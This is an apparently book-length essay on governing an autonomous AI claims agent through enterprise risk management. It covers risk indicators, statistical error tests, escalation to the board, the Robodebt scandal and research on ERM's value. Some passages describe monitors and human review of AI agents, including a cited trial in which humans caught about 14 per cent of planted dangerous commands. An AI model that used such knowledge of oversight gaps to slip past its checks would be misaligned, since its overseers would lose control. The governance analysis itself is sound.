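A good catch rate would answer Green's claim that people can't do the job, at least for the errors tested, but it would not settle whether an organisation should use the system at all. Green would require agencies to justify using it and show evidence that the proposed oversight works before the public reviews and approves the plan. A company's board could ask for the same two things before an agent makes its first payment. If the measured catch rate is 14 per cent, the insurer should stop counting human review as a control when it calculates residual risk, and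 either lower the agent's limits or stop using it for that work.

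## Monitoring the system and reporting problems upward

Some problems appear only across many claims. The thieves who submit one convincing false claim for $2,000 every hour raise the agent's daily payments from about $240,000 to $256,000. A single day's total normally varies by about $14,000, so nobody would notice the increase. The ten-day average varies by only about $4,500, so an increase of $16,000 stands out. By then the insurer would have lost $160,000, which is within its tolerance of $250,000. Claims also rise and fall with the weather, so the insurer should compare each period with the same weeks in earlier years.

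### Key risk indicators

A key risk indicator is of little use unless someone has to act on it, so each one needs a warning level, a stop level, an owner and a required response. The insurer might choose these for its claims agent.

| Indicator | Warning level | Stop level | Owner | Response at warning, then at stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in randomly sampled claims | 7 in 500 | 12 in 500 | Head of claims | Look for a shared cause, then have handlers approve every payment |
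| Payments that the automatic check refuses | 10 in a day | 50 in a day | Engineer in charge of settings | Read the refused proposals, then suspend the agent |
| Reviewed claims that handlers override | Over 6% or under 1% in a month | Over 15% in a month | Manager of the handlers | Recheck a sample of the reviews, then have handlers approve every payment |
| Near misses | Any | One that could have cost over $250,000 | Risk team | Find out which control failed, then suspend the agent |
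| Payments in any 60 minutes | $45,000 | $50,000 | Supervisor on duty | Look at the latest claims, then pause the agent |

The override rate also triggers a warning when it falls too low, because a very low rate can mean that handlers have stopped checking the system's decisions. A near miss is an error that would have caused a loss if someone had not caught it by luck or at the last moment, such as a duplicate payment that a bank clerk happened to query. Near misses are useful because they are more common than disasters and often have the same causes.

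The spending warning is set three standard deviations above the hourly average, so ordinary variation should trigger it only about three times a year. It helps with a gradual rise in spending, but not with the gang that submits 1,000 false claims an hour. Their payments would raise the hourly total from $30,000 to the warning level in about 27 seconds and to the cap nine seconds later.

Complaints are a poor indicator for this agent. Customers complain when they receive too little, but seldom when they receive too much.

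### How many errors should raise an alarm

The agent normally gets 0.5 per cent of claims wrong, so a sample of 500 should contain 2.5 errors on average. The actual number varies by chance. If errors are rare and independent, it approximately follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k errors is

P(k) = e^(−μ) μᵏ / k!

where μ is the average number. With this formula, the insurer can work out how often an alarm would sound for no reason, and how often it would catch a doubling of the error rate to 1 per cent.

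| Claims sampled | Normal average | Alarm at | False alarms | Chance of catching a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.5 errors | 7 errors | 1.4% | 24% |
| 2,000 | 10 errors | 18 errors | 1.4% | 70% |

The smaller sample would miss a doubled error rate three times out of four. The larger one is much better, but it requires 2,000 claims. The agent processes that many in two and a half days, while reviewers would need 400 hours to check them, at a cost of $24,000. The insurer already checks eight random claims a day, and at that rate it would take a year to reach 2,000.

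These figures also assume that reviewers spot every error in the sample. If they catch only 80 per cent, the chance that the smaller sample reveals a doubling falls from 24 to 11 per cent. It matters less here whether errors are independent, because a fault that makes many claims wrong at once produces far more than seven errors.

A sequential test improves on a fixed sample by updating the result after every claim. Abraham Wald developed the standard version during the Second World War. The insurer divides the probability of the results so far at an error rate of 1 per cent by their probability at 0.5 per cent. This ratio starts at 1. Each error doubles it, because errors are twice as likely at the higher rate, and each correct claim multiplies it by 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995. To roughly match the larger sample's performance, the insurer raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 0.70/0.014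 = 50 and accepts the agent as normal when it falls to 0.30/0.986, or about 0.3.

Six errors in the first 50 claims would trigger an alert immediately, and 240 claims without an error would end the test with a finding that the agent's error rate is normal. On average, the test takes roughly 700 claims if the error rate is normal and 1,300 if it has doubled.

For permanent monitoring, the insurer should reset the ratio to 1 whenever it falls below 1, a method that quality engineers call a cumulative sum chart. Otherwise a good record would delay the detection of a new fault. After 2,000 claims with ten errors, the ratio would be about 0.05, and it would need about 1,600 more claims at the doubled rate to return to 1. Resetting also changes how often false alarms occur, so the insurer has to choose the alarm level again, most easily by simulation.

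Even a sequential test is slow if few people are reviewing claims. At eight claims a day, reviewing 1,300 claims takes about 160 working days. A doubled error rate costs an extra $1,200 a day, so the insurer would lose about $195,000 before the test raised an alarm. Checking 40 claims a day would cut this loss to about $39,000, but would cost $96,000 a year more. The extra checking is worth the money only if the error rate doubles more than about three times in five years. Random sampling is therefore suited to detecting slow deterioration, and the insurer has to rely on running totals to detect sudden failures.

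### Following a breach upward

Escalation inside an organisation concerns the whole system, whereas a single doubtful claim goes to a handler. Suppose a bad update lets the gang's false claims fill the hourly cap. The supervisor on duty pauses the agent and tells the risk team, which checks whether other agents use the same vendor's model. The insurer can decide in advance whom the risk team tells next and what each level may do.

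| Level | Hears | May do |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor on duty | At once, of any warning or stop | Pause the agent or lower its limits without asking |
| Risk team | Within an hour, of any stop | Keep the agent paused, and pause others that may share the fault |
| Executive committee | The same day, if losses could pass $125,000 or the agent will be off for more than a day | Move staff to claims, inform customers and regulators, or end the use |
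| Board | Within two days, if losses passed $250,000 or would have done so without the cap | Change the risk appetite or withdraw approval for the agent |

In this example the insurer might lose only $50,000, but the board should still hear about the fault, because without a cap it could have cost $8 million. If nobody at one level responds in time, the report should go to the next level automatically. The risk team should also be able to write to the board directly, since managers responsible for a problem have reason to understate it.

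Everyone listed in the table may reduce the agent's autonomy, but nobody should be able to restore it alone, because restarting a faulty agent is far worse than pausing one unnecessarily. The head of claims could propose a restart, and the risk team would have to agree. If the board withdrew its approval, only the board should be able to reinstate it.

Before the agent is restarted, engineers should be able to reproduce the cause of the failure. The corrected agent should then correctly decide the claims it got wrong and a set of older ones. After that, handlers could approve every payment for a trial period. A sequential test is fairer than requiring a trial without errors, because a healthy agent has only a 5 per cent chance of deciding 600 claims in a row correctly. At the settings above, though, the test would clear an agent with a doubled error rate 30 per cent of the time. Reducing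 that to 5 per cent takes about 1,900 claims on average, or 16 days' work for three handlers. The insurer could shorten the wait by first letting the agent pay small claims alone.

### Reassessment after a change

The insurer needs a list of the changes that should make it reassess the agent. According to EY's *COSO 2026 and the governance shift in AI-enabled decision-making*, model updates, data drift, changes in autonomy and vendor releases often occur between scheduled assessments. EY advises companies to define which events require escalation or a change in controls. The list for the claims agent should also include a new tool, a higher limit, fewer reviewers, and any incident at the insurer or at another company using the same model.

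Each event should lead to specific work. When the agent gets a new tool, assessors trace again what the agent can read and change. After an incident, the risk team checks whether the same fault could occur elsewhere. After a model update, the insurer replays old claims and restarts its error test, because results from the old version are weak evidence about the new one. If the vendor updates the model every month, eight reviews a day produce about 170 checked claims per version, far too few for the test to reach a conclusion. The insurer would do better to review many claims in the first days after each update and fewer afterwards.

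Some changes have no obvious date. RSM Canada's *Is generative AI being used to make decisions you cannot account for?* (2026) describes "efficiency creep", in which a pilot begins with close human review, pressure to expand reduces that review, and the software moves from assisting to deciding without anyone having defined when this happens. (EY and RSM both sell advice on such controls.) The insurer can detect this drift by measuring the share of claims the agent pays without review, and reassess the agent when that share rises ten percentage points above the level the board approved. An annual review is still useful for changes that nobody thought to list.

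### Robodebt

All this assumes that people act on the warnings they receive. They did not in Australia's Robodebt scheme, a well-documented case that ran from 2015 to 2019. The Department of Human Services used the scheme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces much of the official account. Software compared the income people had declared with their employers' tax records. If a person did not explain a difference, the software divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights in the period and demanded repayment for any fortnight in which the averaged income was too high for the benefit paid. Compliance officers had previously reviewed about 20,000 files a year, but the new plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments.

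Averaging income gives wrong results for anyone with irregular work. Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, and earns nothing and claims benefits for the other half. Her yearly income of $13,000 averages $500 a fortnight, so the software calculates that she earned $500 for each fortnight in which she truthfully reported nothing.

Some officials objected before the scheme began. Macdonald (2023) recounts in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* that an assistant director complained in 2014 that the proposal was going ahead without testing with legal or outside experts. That year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. The proposal that a Cabinet committee approved in March 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem.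 The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a Human Services manager had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services by saying that the scheme would not use averaging. The committee had little chance of discovering this itself because it had 51 proposals from the social services portfolio alone and worked mainly from summaries.

The next warning came from the pilot. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme calculated that, if the pilot's results were repeated at full scale, 60 per cent of the planned cases would produce debts that were probably inaccurate. Detecting an error rate that high takes no sophisticated statistics, because a sample of ten debts would have only about one chance in 10,000 of containing no errors. But managers measured success by the number of reviews and the money saved, and a false debt increased both. In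 2016 their briefings to the minister left out staff concerns and the system's faults. An insurer would have the same problem if it let an agent refuse claims and judged the agent by how much money it saved.

Public criticism forced a pause in January 2017, and the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, began an inquiry. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official in the policy department intentionally misled the Ombudsman. According to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*, the Royal Commission found that the Ombudsman's report gave the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy" by not confronting its legality. Human Services had also hired PwC consultants to examine the scheme. The Northern Daily Leader reports that PwC never delivered its final report, only a presentation that was much less critical.

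The scheme resumed and grew. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) reports 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 afterwards, so about four-fifths of them came after the warnings were public.

Individual appeals could also have stopped robodebt. Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, repeatedly ruled that the debts were not legally enforceable. *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (The New Daily, 2023) reports that the department usually appealed quickly when a major policy was at stake, but never appealed these rulings. *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (The New Daily, 2023) quotes the manager of the appeals branch as saying that 400 staff could not read all 13,000 of the tribunal's decisions each year. That is about 33 decisions per person. Each ruling against a debt in effect overrode the system, and someone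 who counted and compared the rulings would have seen that they had the same cause.

Some people the department pursued for these debts died by suicide. The Royal Commission found that each death may have led to a review of that person's case, but none led either department to examine the scheme as a whole. The government's lawyers finally advised in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging were unlawful, and two months later the government stopped raising debts based on averaged income alone. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.75 billion in debts.

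Many officials already knew of the problem, so better indicators alone would probably not have prevented this. A stop level set before the pilot, such as no expansion if more than 5 per cent of debts were wrong, would at least have forced managers who wanted to expand the scheme to overrule it openly. Separate reporting channels would also have helped. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that officials bring important tribunal rulings to senior staff, that managers review and respond to frontline employees' concerns, and that the government consider giving an independent body the power to audit automated decisions. It also recommended a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman. The government accepted all the recommendations at least in principle. But none of them can make leaders want to hear bad news, and the Royal Commissioner wrote that preventing another such scheme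 would depend on the will of the government of the day.

### What risk teams report doing

Surveys from 2026 suggest that companies take AI risk seriously but are poorly prepared to act on warnings. Help Net Security's *Companies going all in on AI could see their strategy backfire* (2026) describes several by the research firm Gartner. In one, 308 risk managers, auditors and executives ranked emerging risks, and four of the top five involved AI. An earlier survey, of 225 senior risk and assurance leaders in 2025, found that 54 per cent of their organisations recorded AI both as a separate entry in the risk register and within other entries. The share that recorded it only as a separate entry fell from 36 to 23 per cent in a year. This is an improvement, because a fault in an AI system can appear as a payment loss, a privacy breach or a legal claim.

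Senior managers' attention varies more. AICPA and CIMA, an American and a British accounting body, worked with North Carolina State University to survey 1,735 executives. *Global Survey Reveals Growing AI Adoption Gap* (2026) reports that 30 per cent said AI risk was a focus of their executive leadership, compared with 65 per cent at the 453 organisations where AI had changed the business most. Only about a quarter of all respondents thought their organisation had adequate AI skills, IT systems or regulatory preparation.

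Risk teams are also cautious about using AI themselves. Onspring (2026), which sells software to such teams, found that nearly 45 per cent of organisations were only experimenting with AI and 13.5 per cent had built it into their core work. Its announcement does not give the number of respondents. Ye (2026) similarly reports in *Risk managers go softly-softly on AI adoption* that enterprise risk teams were still testing most of their uses of AI. Few risk teams are therefore likely to have software that monitors an agent continuously.

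ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 people in these and related fields, and the most worrying answers were about stopping AI systems. IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI* reports that 56 per cent did not know how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident, and 39 per cent did not know whether their organisation had a documented way to shut one down or override it. Some of their employers may have a good procedure that these respondents never needed to learn, but a procedure is of little use if the staff on duty don't know it. The insurer can test this by asking a supervisor, without notice, to pause the claims agent and timing how long it takes.

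## What enterprise risk management has done for companies that adopted it

The controls on the claims agent all start with a board that sets a risk appetite and holds the company to it. If companies that work this way do no better than others, an insurer has less reason to expect that extending ERM to software will help. COSO claims that the benefits of ERM far outweigh the costs. Researchers have tested claims like this mostly on insurers and banks, by comparing the value and volatility of their shares.

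### How researchers recognise ERM

A company doesn't have to announce that it has adopted ERM, so researchers look for outward signs. Many early studies used the appointment of a chief risk officer, the executive in charge of company-wide risk. An appointment is easy to date, but *Value of investing in ERM* lists several ways it can mislead. The new officer may not practise ERM, may be replacing a previous one, or may only have a new title, and some insurers appoint one without reporting it. Other researchers search company filings for phrases that suggest ERM, use a rating agency's grades, or build an index from facts about how a company organises its risk team.

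If researchers make random errors about which companies have ERM, it will look less effective than it is. Suppose ERM raises a company's value by 10 per cent, but a fifth of the companies counted as having it don't, and a tenth of the others do. The measured difference will be only about 7 per cent.

Selection is a worse problem because it can make ERM appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose ERM does nothing and good managers raise a company's value by 10 per cent. If 60 per cent of companies with ERM have good managers, compared with 30 per cent of the rest, the companies with ERM will be worth about 3 per cent more. Selection can also make ERM look worse than it is, because a company that adopts it after heavy losses may be worth less than its competitors for years as a result of those losses.

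Earlier research on hedging shows how later studies can weaken a promising result. One study of large companies found that those using derivatives to protect themselves against changes in exchange rates were worth almost 5 per cent more than those that didn't. But McShane, Nair and Rustambekov (2010) report in *Does Enterprise Risk Management Increase Firm Value?* that later researchers found most non-financial companies' derivatives positions too small to affect their value much. Among oil and gas producers, hedgers were worth no more than the others.

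### A premium among American insurers

The best-known estimate of ERM's value comes from Hoyt and Liebenberg's *The Value of Enterprise Risk Management* (2011), which followed 117 listed American insurers from 1998 to 2005. According to SMU's *Value of ERM Synopsis*, they searched for phrases such as "holistic risk management" and "chief risk officer", then read each result to confirm it was evidence of ERM. They found 23 adopters.

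They measured value by Tobin's Q, which compares what investors think a company is worth with what its assets would cost to replace. For an insurer it is approximately

Q = (market value of shares + book value of liabilities) / book value of assets

The average Q was 1.128 for insurers with ERM and 1.085 for the others, a difference of about 4 per cent. In *Evidence of the Value of Enterprise Risk Management* (2015), Hoyt and Liebenberg accounted for selection by estimating two equations together, one for which insurers use ERM and one for what they are worth. The estimated premium rose to about 20 per cent, or 0.199 in units of Q, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.10 to 0.30.

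That increase is suspicious because, if well-run insurers adopt ERM, correcting for selection should shrink the premium, but here it grew fivefold. The measured differences between the two groups explain little of the growth, since size, the most obvious difference, has almost no effect on value in the model. The correction therefore seems to imply that the adopters would have been worth less than similar insurers without ERM. In the same model, insurers whose value had just risen were, if anything, more likely to use ERM, which is evidence against the explanation that the adopters turned to it because they were in trouble. The method also assumes that some factors, such as how many shares institutions own, affect the use of ERM without affecting value directly, but institutional ownership may be linked to value because large investors prefer valuable insurers.

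The size of the premium is also hard to believe. Take an insurer with assets of $10 billion and liabilities of $8 billion, which is close to the sample's typical ratio. At a Q of 1.085, its shares are worth $2.85 billion. Adding 0.199 to Q would add $1.99 billion, or about 70 per cent, to their value. Few programmes do that, and if ERM did, it is odd that only 23 of 117 insurers had been seen to adopt it by 2005. Even the simple difference of 0.043 would raise the value of the shares by 15 per cent, which is still a large gain.

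Hoyt and Liebenberg also describe one adopter, the insurer ACE, in detail. ACE hired a vice-president of enterprise risk in late 2002. He drew attention to $15 billion that other insurers owed ACE under reinsurance contracts, and ACE began to reduce the sum and to buy cover from safer companies. Its market value rose by 50 per cent from 2002 to 2003, but share prices in general also rose in 2003, so the increase is weak evidence of ERM's effect. The $15 billion is more persuasive evidence, because such exposure builds up when each department buys its own protection.

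*The Impact of Enterprise Risk Management on the Marginal Cost of Reducing Risk* (Eckles, Hoyt and Miller, 2011) reports that Beasley, Pagach and Warr studied 120 announcements of senior risk appointments between 1992 and 2003 and found no significant change in share prices on average. Investors therefore did not react as though ERM were worth 20 per cent. They may have expected the appointments, or waited to see what the new officers did. Outside finance, the reaction was better at larger companies and at those with volatile earnings, which plausibly have more to gain from ERM.

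### Better controls, but no gain from coordination

McShane, Nair and Rustambekov used a finer measure, the five-level grades that the rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) began giving insurers' risk management in 2006. An insurer graded "adequate" controls its losses reliably but may still manage each risk separately. A "strong" insurer also coordinates its risks across the company and prepares for new ones. The researchers compared the grades of 82 listed insurers in April 2008 with their value at the end of that year. The last column of this table adjusts for size, debt, profitability and several other differences.

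| Grade | Insurers | Average Q | Adjusted difference from the third grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 6 | 0.96 | −0.14 |
| Adequate | 45 | 0.93 | −0.09 |
| Adequate, positive trend | 12 | 0.99 | – |
| Strong | 14 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Excellent | 5 | 0.96 | −0.06 |

Value rises up to the third grade and then stops rising. McShane and colleagues regard the first three grades as levels of traditional risk management and only the top two as ERM. On that reading, insurers gained from controlling their losses well but not from coordinating risks across the company, which is what distinguishes ERM. The extremely bad conditions of 2008 should have favoured the top grades, since S&P expected "strong" and "excellent" insurers to lose less in such times.

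Only 19 insurers had the top two grades, and a single year's comparison cannot show what happens when an insurer improves. For the "excellent" group, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.15 in Q to a gain of about 0.04, which rules out another premium of 0.2 on top of the third grade but not a modest one. Even the gain at the lower grades may not come from better management, because S&P's view of risk management counts towards an insurer's overall rating, and customers pay more for a policy from a highly rated company.

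Other researchers found the opposite. *The Valuation Implications of Enterprise Risk Management Maturity* used scores from an industry questionnaire between 2006 and 2011, and reports that companies with mature ERM were worth about 25 per cent more. Executives' engagement mattered most. But risk managers rated their own companies, and those at thriving companies may have been generous. *Market Reactions to ERM Adoption* describes most of the literature as favourable, but cites Beasley and McShane among those who found no effect, and one study, by Lin, Wen and Yu, which claims that ERM destroys value. One possible reason is that learning ERM takes companies a long time and a lot of effort.

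### Less volatility for the same money

Eckles, Hoyt and Miller offer a clearer account of how ERM could help. Their model compares two ways of spending the same budget on insurance, which the company can buy at a fair price. With some invented figures, it works like this:

1. Department A has a 30 per cent chance of losing $1 million. Department B has a 20 per cent chance of losing $1.5 million and a 10 per cent chance of losing $3 million.
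2. Without ERM, each department gets $300,000 to protect itself. A insures its whole loss, and B insures only the $3 million one. The company still has a 20 per cent chance of losing $1.5 million, and the standard deviation of its loss is $600,000.
3. With ERM, a central officer spends the whole $600,000 on B, which has the larger losses. The company keeps A's 30 per cent chance of losing $1 million, and the standard deviation falls to about $460,000.

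The expected uninsured loss is $300,000 with or without ERM, but the company with ERM is more stable. It could instead keep its old level of stability and spend less, or take more risk elsewhere.

Eckles and colleagues found that insurers' share prices became less volatile after the companies adopted ERM, and that the reduction grew over time. Profit per unit of volatility also rose. The reduction may have grown because ERM takes years to learn, but it could also have grown because the companies were becoming larger and steadier for other reasons. In Hoyt and Liebenberg's sample, insurers with ERM had returns about a quarter less volatile than those of other insurers, but they were also much larger.

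Lower volatility is easier to attribute to ERM than a higher share price because risk managers' work affects it more directly. But lower volatility is not always a benefit. ERM allows a company to take more risk where it has an advantage, so a programme could work as the board intended and still make the shares more volatile.

### Banks in the financial crisis

The evidence most relevant to rare, large failures comes from banks. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American bank holding companies that together held 78 per cent of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They used the banks' public filings to build an index that reflects whether a bank has an officer responsible for risk across the company, how important that officer is, and how well the board oversees risk. They measured tail risk by expected shortfall, the average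 loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5 per cent of trading days, or about 12 or 13 days a year.

Banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk in the crisis years of 2007 and 2008. They also had fewer bad loans, higher profits relative to assets and better share returns. From 1995 to 2010, a bank with stronger risk controls in one year tended to have lower tail risk in the next. This comparison accounts for permanent differences between banks, so a lasting tradition of caution at some of them cannot fully explain the result.

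A change in caution might explain the link between stronger risk controls and lower risk. A bank that becomes more cautious after a scare may cut its risks and promote its risk officer in the same year, without the promotion causing the cut. Ellul and Yerramilli consider this possibility important in practice and very difficult to separate from a true effect, though their further tests suggest that it does not explain the whole relationship. They also found that banks with high tail risk in the Russian crisis of 1998 had weaker risk controls than other banks over the following eleven years. Those banks don't seem to have learned much from the crisis, which suggests that habits and business models shape both risks and controls.

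In ordinary years, banks with strong risk controls had no better share returns than other banks. If the benefit appears mainly in a crisis, a study of calm years could miss it, and a board could be tempted to cut the controls just before the bank needs them.

### Risk officers who brought more risk

Hiring a risk officer may also lead a company to take more risk. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) examined why American banks bought far more new and untested derivatives after many of them had appointed chief risk officers. The study covered 157 of the largest banks, according to Ncontracts' *3 Reasons Chief Risk Officers Fail* (2017). Banks that appointed a chief risk officer went on to use more of these risky derivatives.

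Pernell and colleagues propose two explanations. The first is that risk officers came in aiming to maximise returns for a given amount of risk. In an American Sociological Association press release, Pernell says they "rebranded themselves" and came to see the banks' safety margins as a cost to shareholders. Derivatives helped them raise risk to the permitted limit. The second is moral licensing, the tendency to feel free to behave badly after doing something good. Once a bank had an expert in charge of risk, other managers may have felt less need to be careful.

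Pernell and colleagues looked at whether a bank had a risk officer, while Ellul and Yerramilli's index also reflects how much standing the officer has, so their findings don't necessarily conflict. A bank can appoint a risk officer without giving them the power to refuse a trade. Ellul and Yerramilli cite related research that found mortgage lenders' loans defaulted less often when the risk manager received a larger share of the top executives' pay.

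Cause and effect could also run the other way. Ellul and Yerramilli found stronger risk functions at banks with larger derivatives trading operations, and a bank that planned to trade more derivatives would have good reason to hire a risk officer first. A larger holding of derivatives is also not itself a loss. Still, these products did great damage in 2008, and the idea that a safeguard makes people careless does not depend on the banking data alone. Ellul (2015), in *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance*, concludes that strong risk functions can restrain tail risk when they suit the company's business model and culture, which a board cannot achieve just by appointing a risk officer.

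One way to avoid the selection problem is to study companies that were legally required to adopt ERM. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required American banks with more than $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with more than $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold for a risk committee to $50 billion. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk* treats the law as a natural experiment, because banks near a threshold are otherwise similar and did not choose which side of it to be on. The researchers acknowledge that banks may treat a compulsory risk officer as a nuisance and carry on as before, so the experiment tests the effect of ERM imposed by a government rather than ERM used by a willing board.

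### Records in place of judgement

In *The risk management of nothing*, the accounting scholar Michael Power (2009) argues that ERM helped to cause the financial crisis. He objects first to companies treating risk appetite as a figure that the board sets and staff apply. He thinks appetite emerges from continual argument inside an organisation, about values as well as numbers. A board that adopts a figure without that argument has no shared understanding of why the limit exists.

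Power's second objection is that ERM follows "the logic of the audit trail". Managers learn to produce records an auditor can check, such as registers, approvals and signed reports, and these come to be treated as control itself. He had already described ERM in *Organized Uncertainty* as a myth of control that meets a social demand for evidence. With the claims agent, for example, a handler who approves 40 claims a day could leave 40 complete records, however little time she spent on each. An auditor who checks that every escalated claim has an approval would find nothing wrong. Risk & Regulation's *Artefacts of risk management* raises the related worry that accountability may crowd out performance, because people focus on the record they will be judged by.

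The third objection is that ERM looks at risk from inside one company, but in 2008 losses spread through the connections between companies. If ten insurers rent the same model from one vendor, a bad update could leave customers across the country unpaid in the same week, even if each insurer's losses stay within its tolerance. *The risk management of nothing* concludes that the security ERM provides is limited at best and "at worst it is illusory".

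Defenders of enterprise risk management can answer part of this criticism. Records often make judgement possible later, as when investigators reconstructed Knight Capital's failure or the Royal Commission traced who had known what about Robodebt. Hasty approvals would be visible in a log of review times. Power's paper is also an essay and doesn't measure how often paperwork displaces thought. Ellul and Yerramilli's bank study provides indirect evidence. Its index is based on documents that banks published about themselves, and if those documents had been a mere formality, higher scores on the index would probably not have been associated with smaller losses in the crisis.

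That answer meets the second objection better than the third. Power suggests that companies could learn from business continuity management, or planning how to keep working after something has failed. The insurer would have to plan for a week without the agent, when its own claims handlers could not keep up with the claims.

### Research since 2024

Newer studies have not settled whether ERM improves performance. *From Risk to Value*, a preprint, reviews 79 empirical studies published between 2000 and 2024. *Mapping the influence of enterprise risk management*, by Zheng, Hafizuddin-Syah and colleagues, surveys 135 documents, including 27 articles from high-quality journals, and reports that ERM improves companies' performance, especially once it is mature. Both are systematic reviews. A meta-analysis would also pool the estimates and test whether journals have favoured positive ones, but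 it could not remove a bias that most of the studies share. If well-managed companies tend to adopt ERM, the studies could consistently find a premium among adopters that ERM did not cause.

*Enterprise Risk Management, Financial Reporting and Firm Operations* (2025) covers 648 companies and finds that those with ERM went on to have more reliable financial reports and steadier cash flows and share returns. The researchers repeated the analysis after matching each company with ERM to a similar one without it. Matching helps control for differences that appear in the accounts, such as size and debt, but not for differences in the quality of managers. The data end in 2014, before any of these companies could have used an agent built on a language model.

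The newer results strengthen the case that companies with ERM are steadier. They don't establish how much of that steadiness is due to ERM, and the 20 per cent premium looks no more plausible than before.

### What carries over to autonomous systems

None of these studies measured whether a company's decisions, automated or otherwise, were right, and share prices are far too imprecise to show this. The hourly cap on the claims agent lowers the insurer's expected loss by $108,000 a year, about 0.4 per cent of its $25 million profit, which is too small a change to detect by comparing company values. Share prices can also rise because of harmful decisions. An insurer that let software wrongly refuse honest claims might report higher profits for years, and its Tobin's Q would rise. Separate evidence is needed to show how AI governance affects what systems do.

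The argument for a common budget still applies to autonomous decision systems, because it depends on arithmetic and not on who makes the decisions. The claims department might spend all its review time on its own agent while nobody checks the customer-service agent's changes to bank details. Someone with authority over both budgets could move a reviewer to whichever agent could cause the larger loss. ACE's $15 billion also has a parallel in a single vendor whose model is used by many systems that each look safe.

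The banking studies suggest that naming an owner for each agent will achieve little unless that person can refuse a higher limit or switch the agent off. They also suggest monitoring how managers use the room left under a limit. The claims agent pays about $30,000 an hour under a cap of $50,000, and a manager with the outlook Pernell describes would see the other $20,000 as waste and send the agent more claims. The cap would still hold, but busy hours would regularly reach it, and staff would press for a higher one. Engineers may also test an agent less carefully because they know there is a further check on it.

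Ellul and Yerramilli raise the possibility that even a sophisticated risk team cannot keep up with how quickly traders change a bank's exposure, and software changes it faster. But a risk officer has to restrain traders through argument, rank and pay, while a limit in the payment system blocks a payment automatically. In that respect, controls on software could work better than ERM has worked on people. Managers like those in these studies would still set the limit, though, and could raise it.

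## Evidence that AI governance changes what systems and firms do

The most direct test of AI governance would compare errors, losses and incidents at companies that have it with those at similar companies that don't. A short search found no such study from 2025 or 2026, though one may exist. The published evidence is less direct. Experiments are the strongest kind because the researcher decides who gets the governance control. In a natural experiment, a law or an accident decides instead. Records of individual cases are weaker, and surveys are weakest because they rely on what managers say about their own companies.

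Experiments so far have mostly tested single controls. In Anthropic's trial, for example, an automatic check stopped 89 per cent of planted dangerous commands, while people caught about 14 per cent. This is good evidence that a check can change what an agent does. But governance also includes deciding to install the check, pay for it and leave it on when it slows the work. A trial that gives every participant a working check cannot show whether a risk committee makes those decisions more likely.

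### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, is the nearest thing to a natural experiment. It covers software that employers use to choose whom to hire or promote. Employers must have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year, post a summary of the results on their websites, and notify candidates that the software will assess them (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026).

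The audit's main measure is the impact ratio. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 50 and 40 per cent, so the impact ratio for women is 40/50 = 0.8. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in American discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign that the process may be unfair. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 complies by publishing it, although other discrimination laws still apply.

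Five months after the law took effect, few employers had published audit reports or notices to candidates. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes how 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices, with only 11 employers publishing both.

The other employers may not have broken the law, which applies only if an employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has no such software, considers itself exempt or is ignoring the law, a situation the researchers call "null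 compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

An insurer's own rules could fail in the same way. If the head of claims is allowed to decide whether the claims agent counts as autonomous, she could classify it as advisory because a handler looks through a list of its payments each evening. The strictest controls would then not apply, even though the agent would work as before.

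The published audit results may be too reassuring. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios the researchers collected were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Selective publication could easily explain the difference. Suppose 1,000 employers commission audits and half get a bad result. If 20 per cent of those with good results and 1 per cent of those with bad results publish them, the public sees 100 good audits and five bad ones. About 95 per cent of the published audits would then be good, even though half of all the audits were bad. The fines also give employers little reason to publish a bad result, because a discrimination case can cost much more than the $547,500 a year that a single violation costs at the top rate of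 $1,500 a day.

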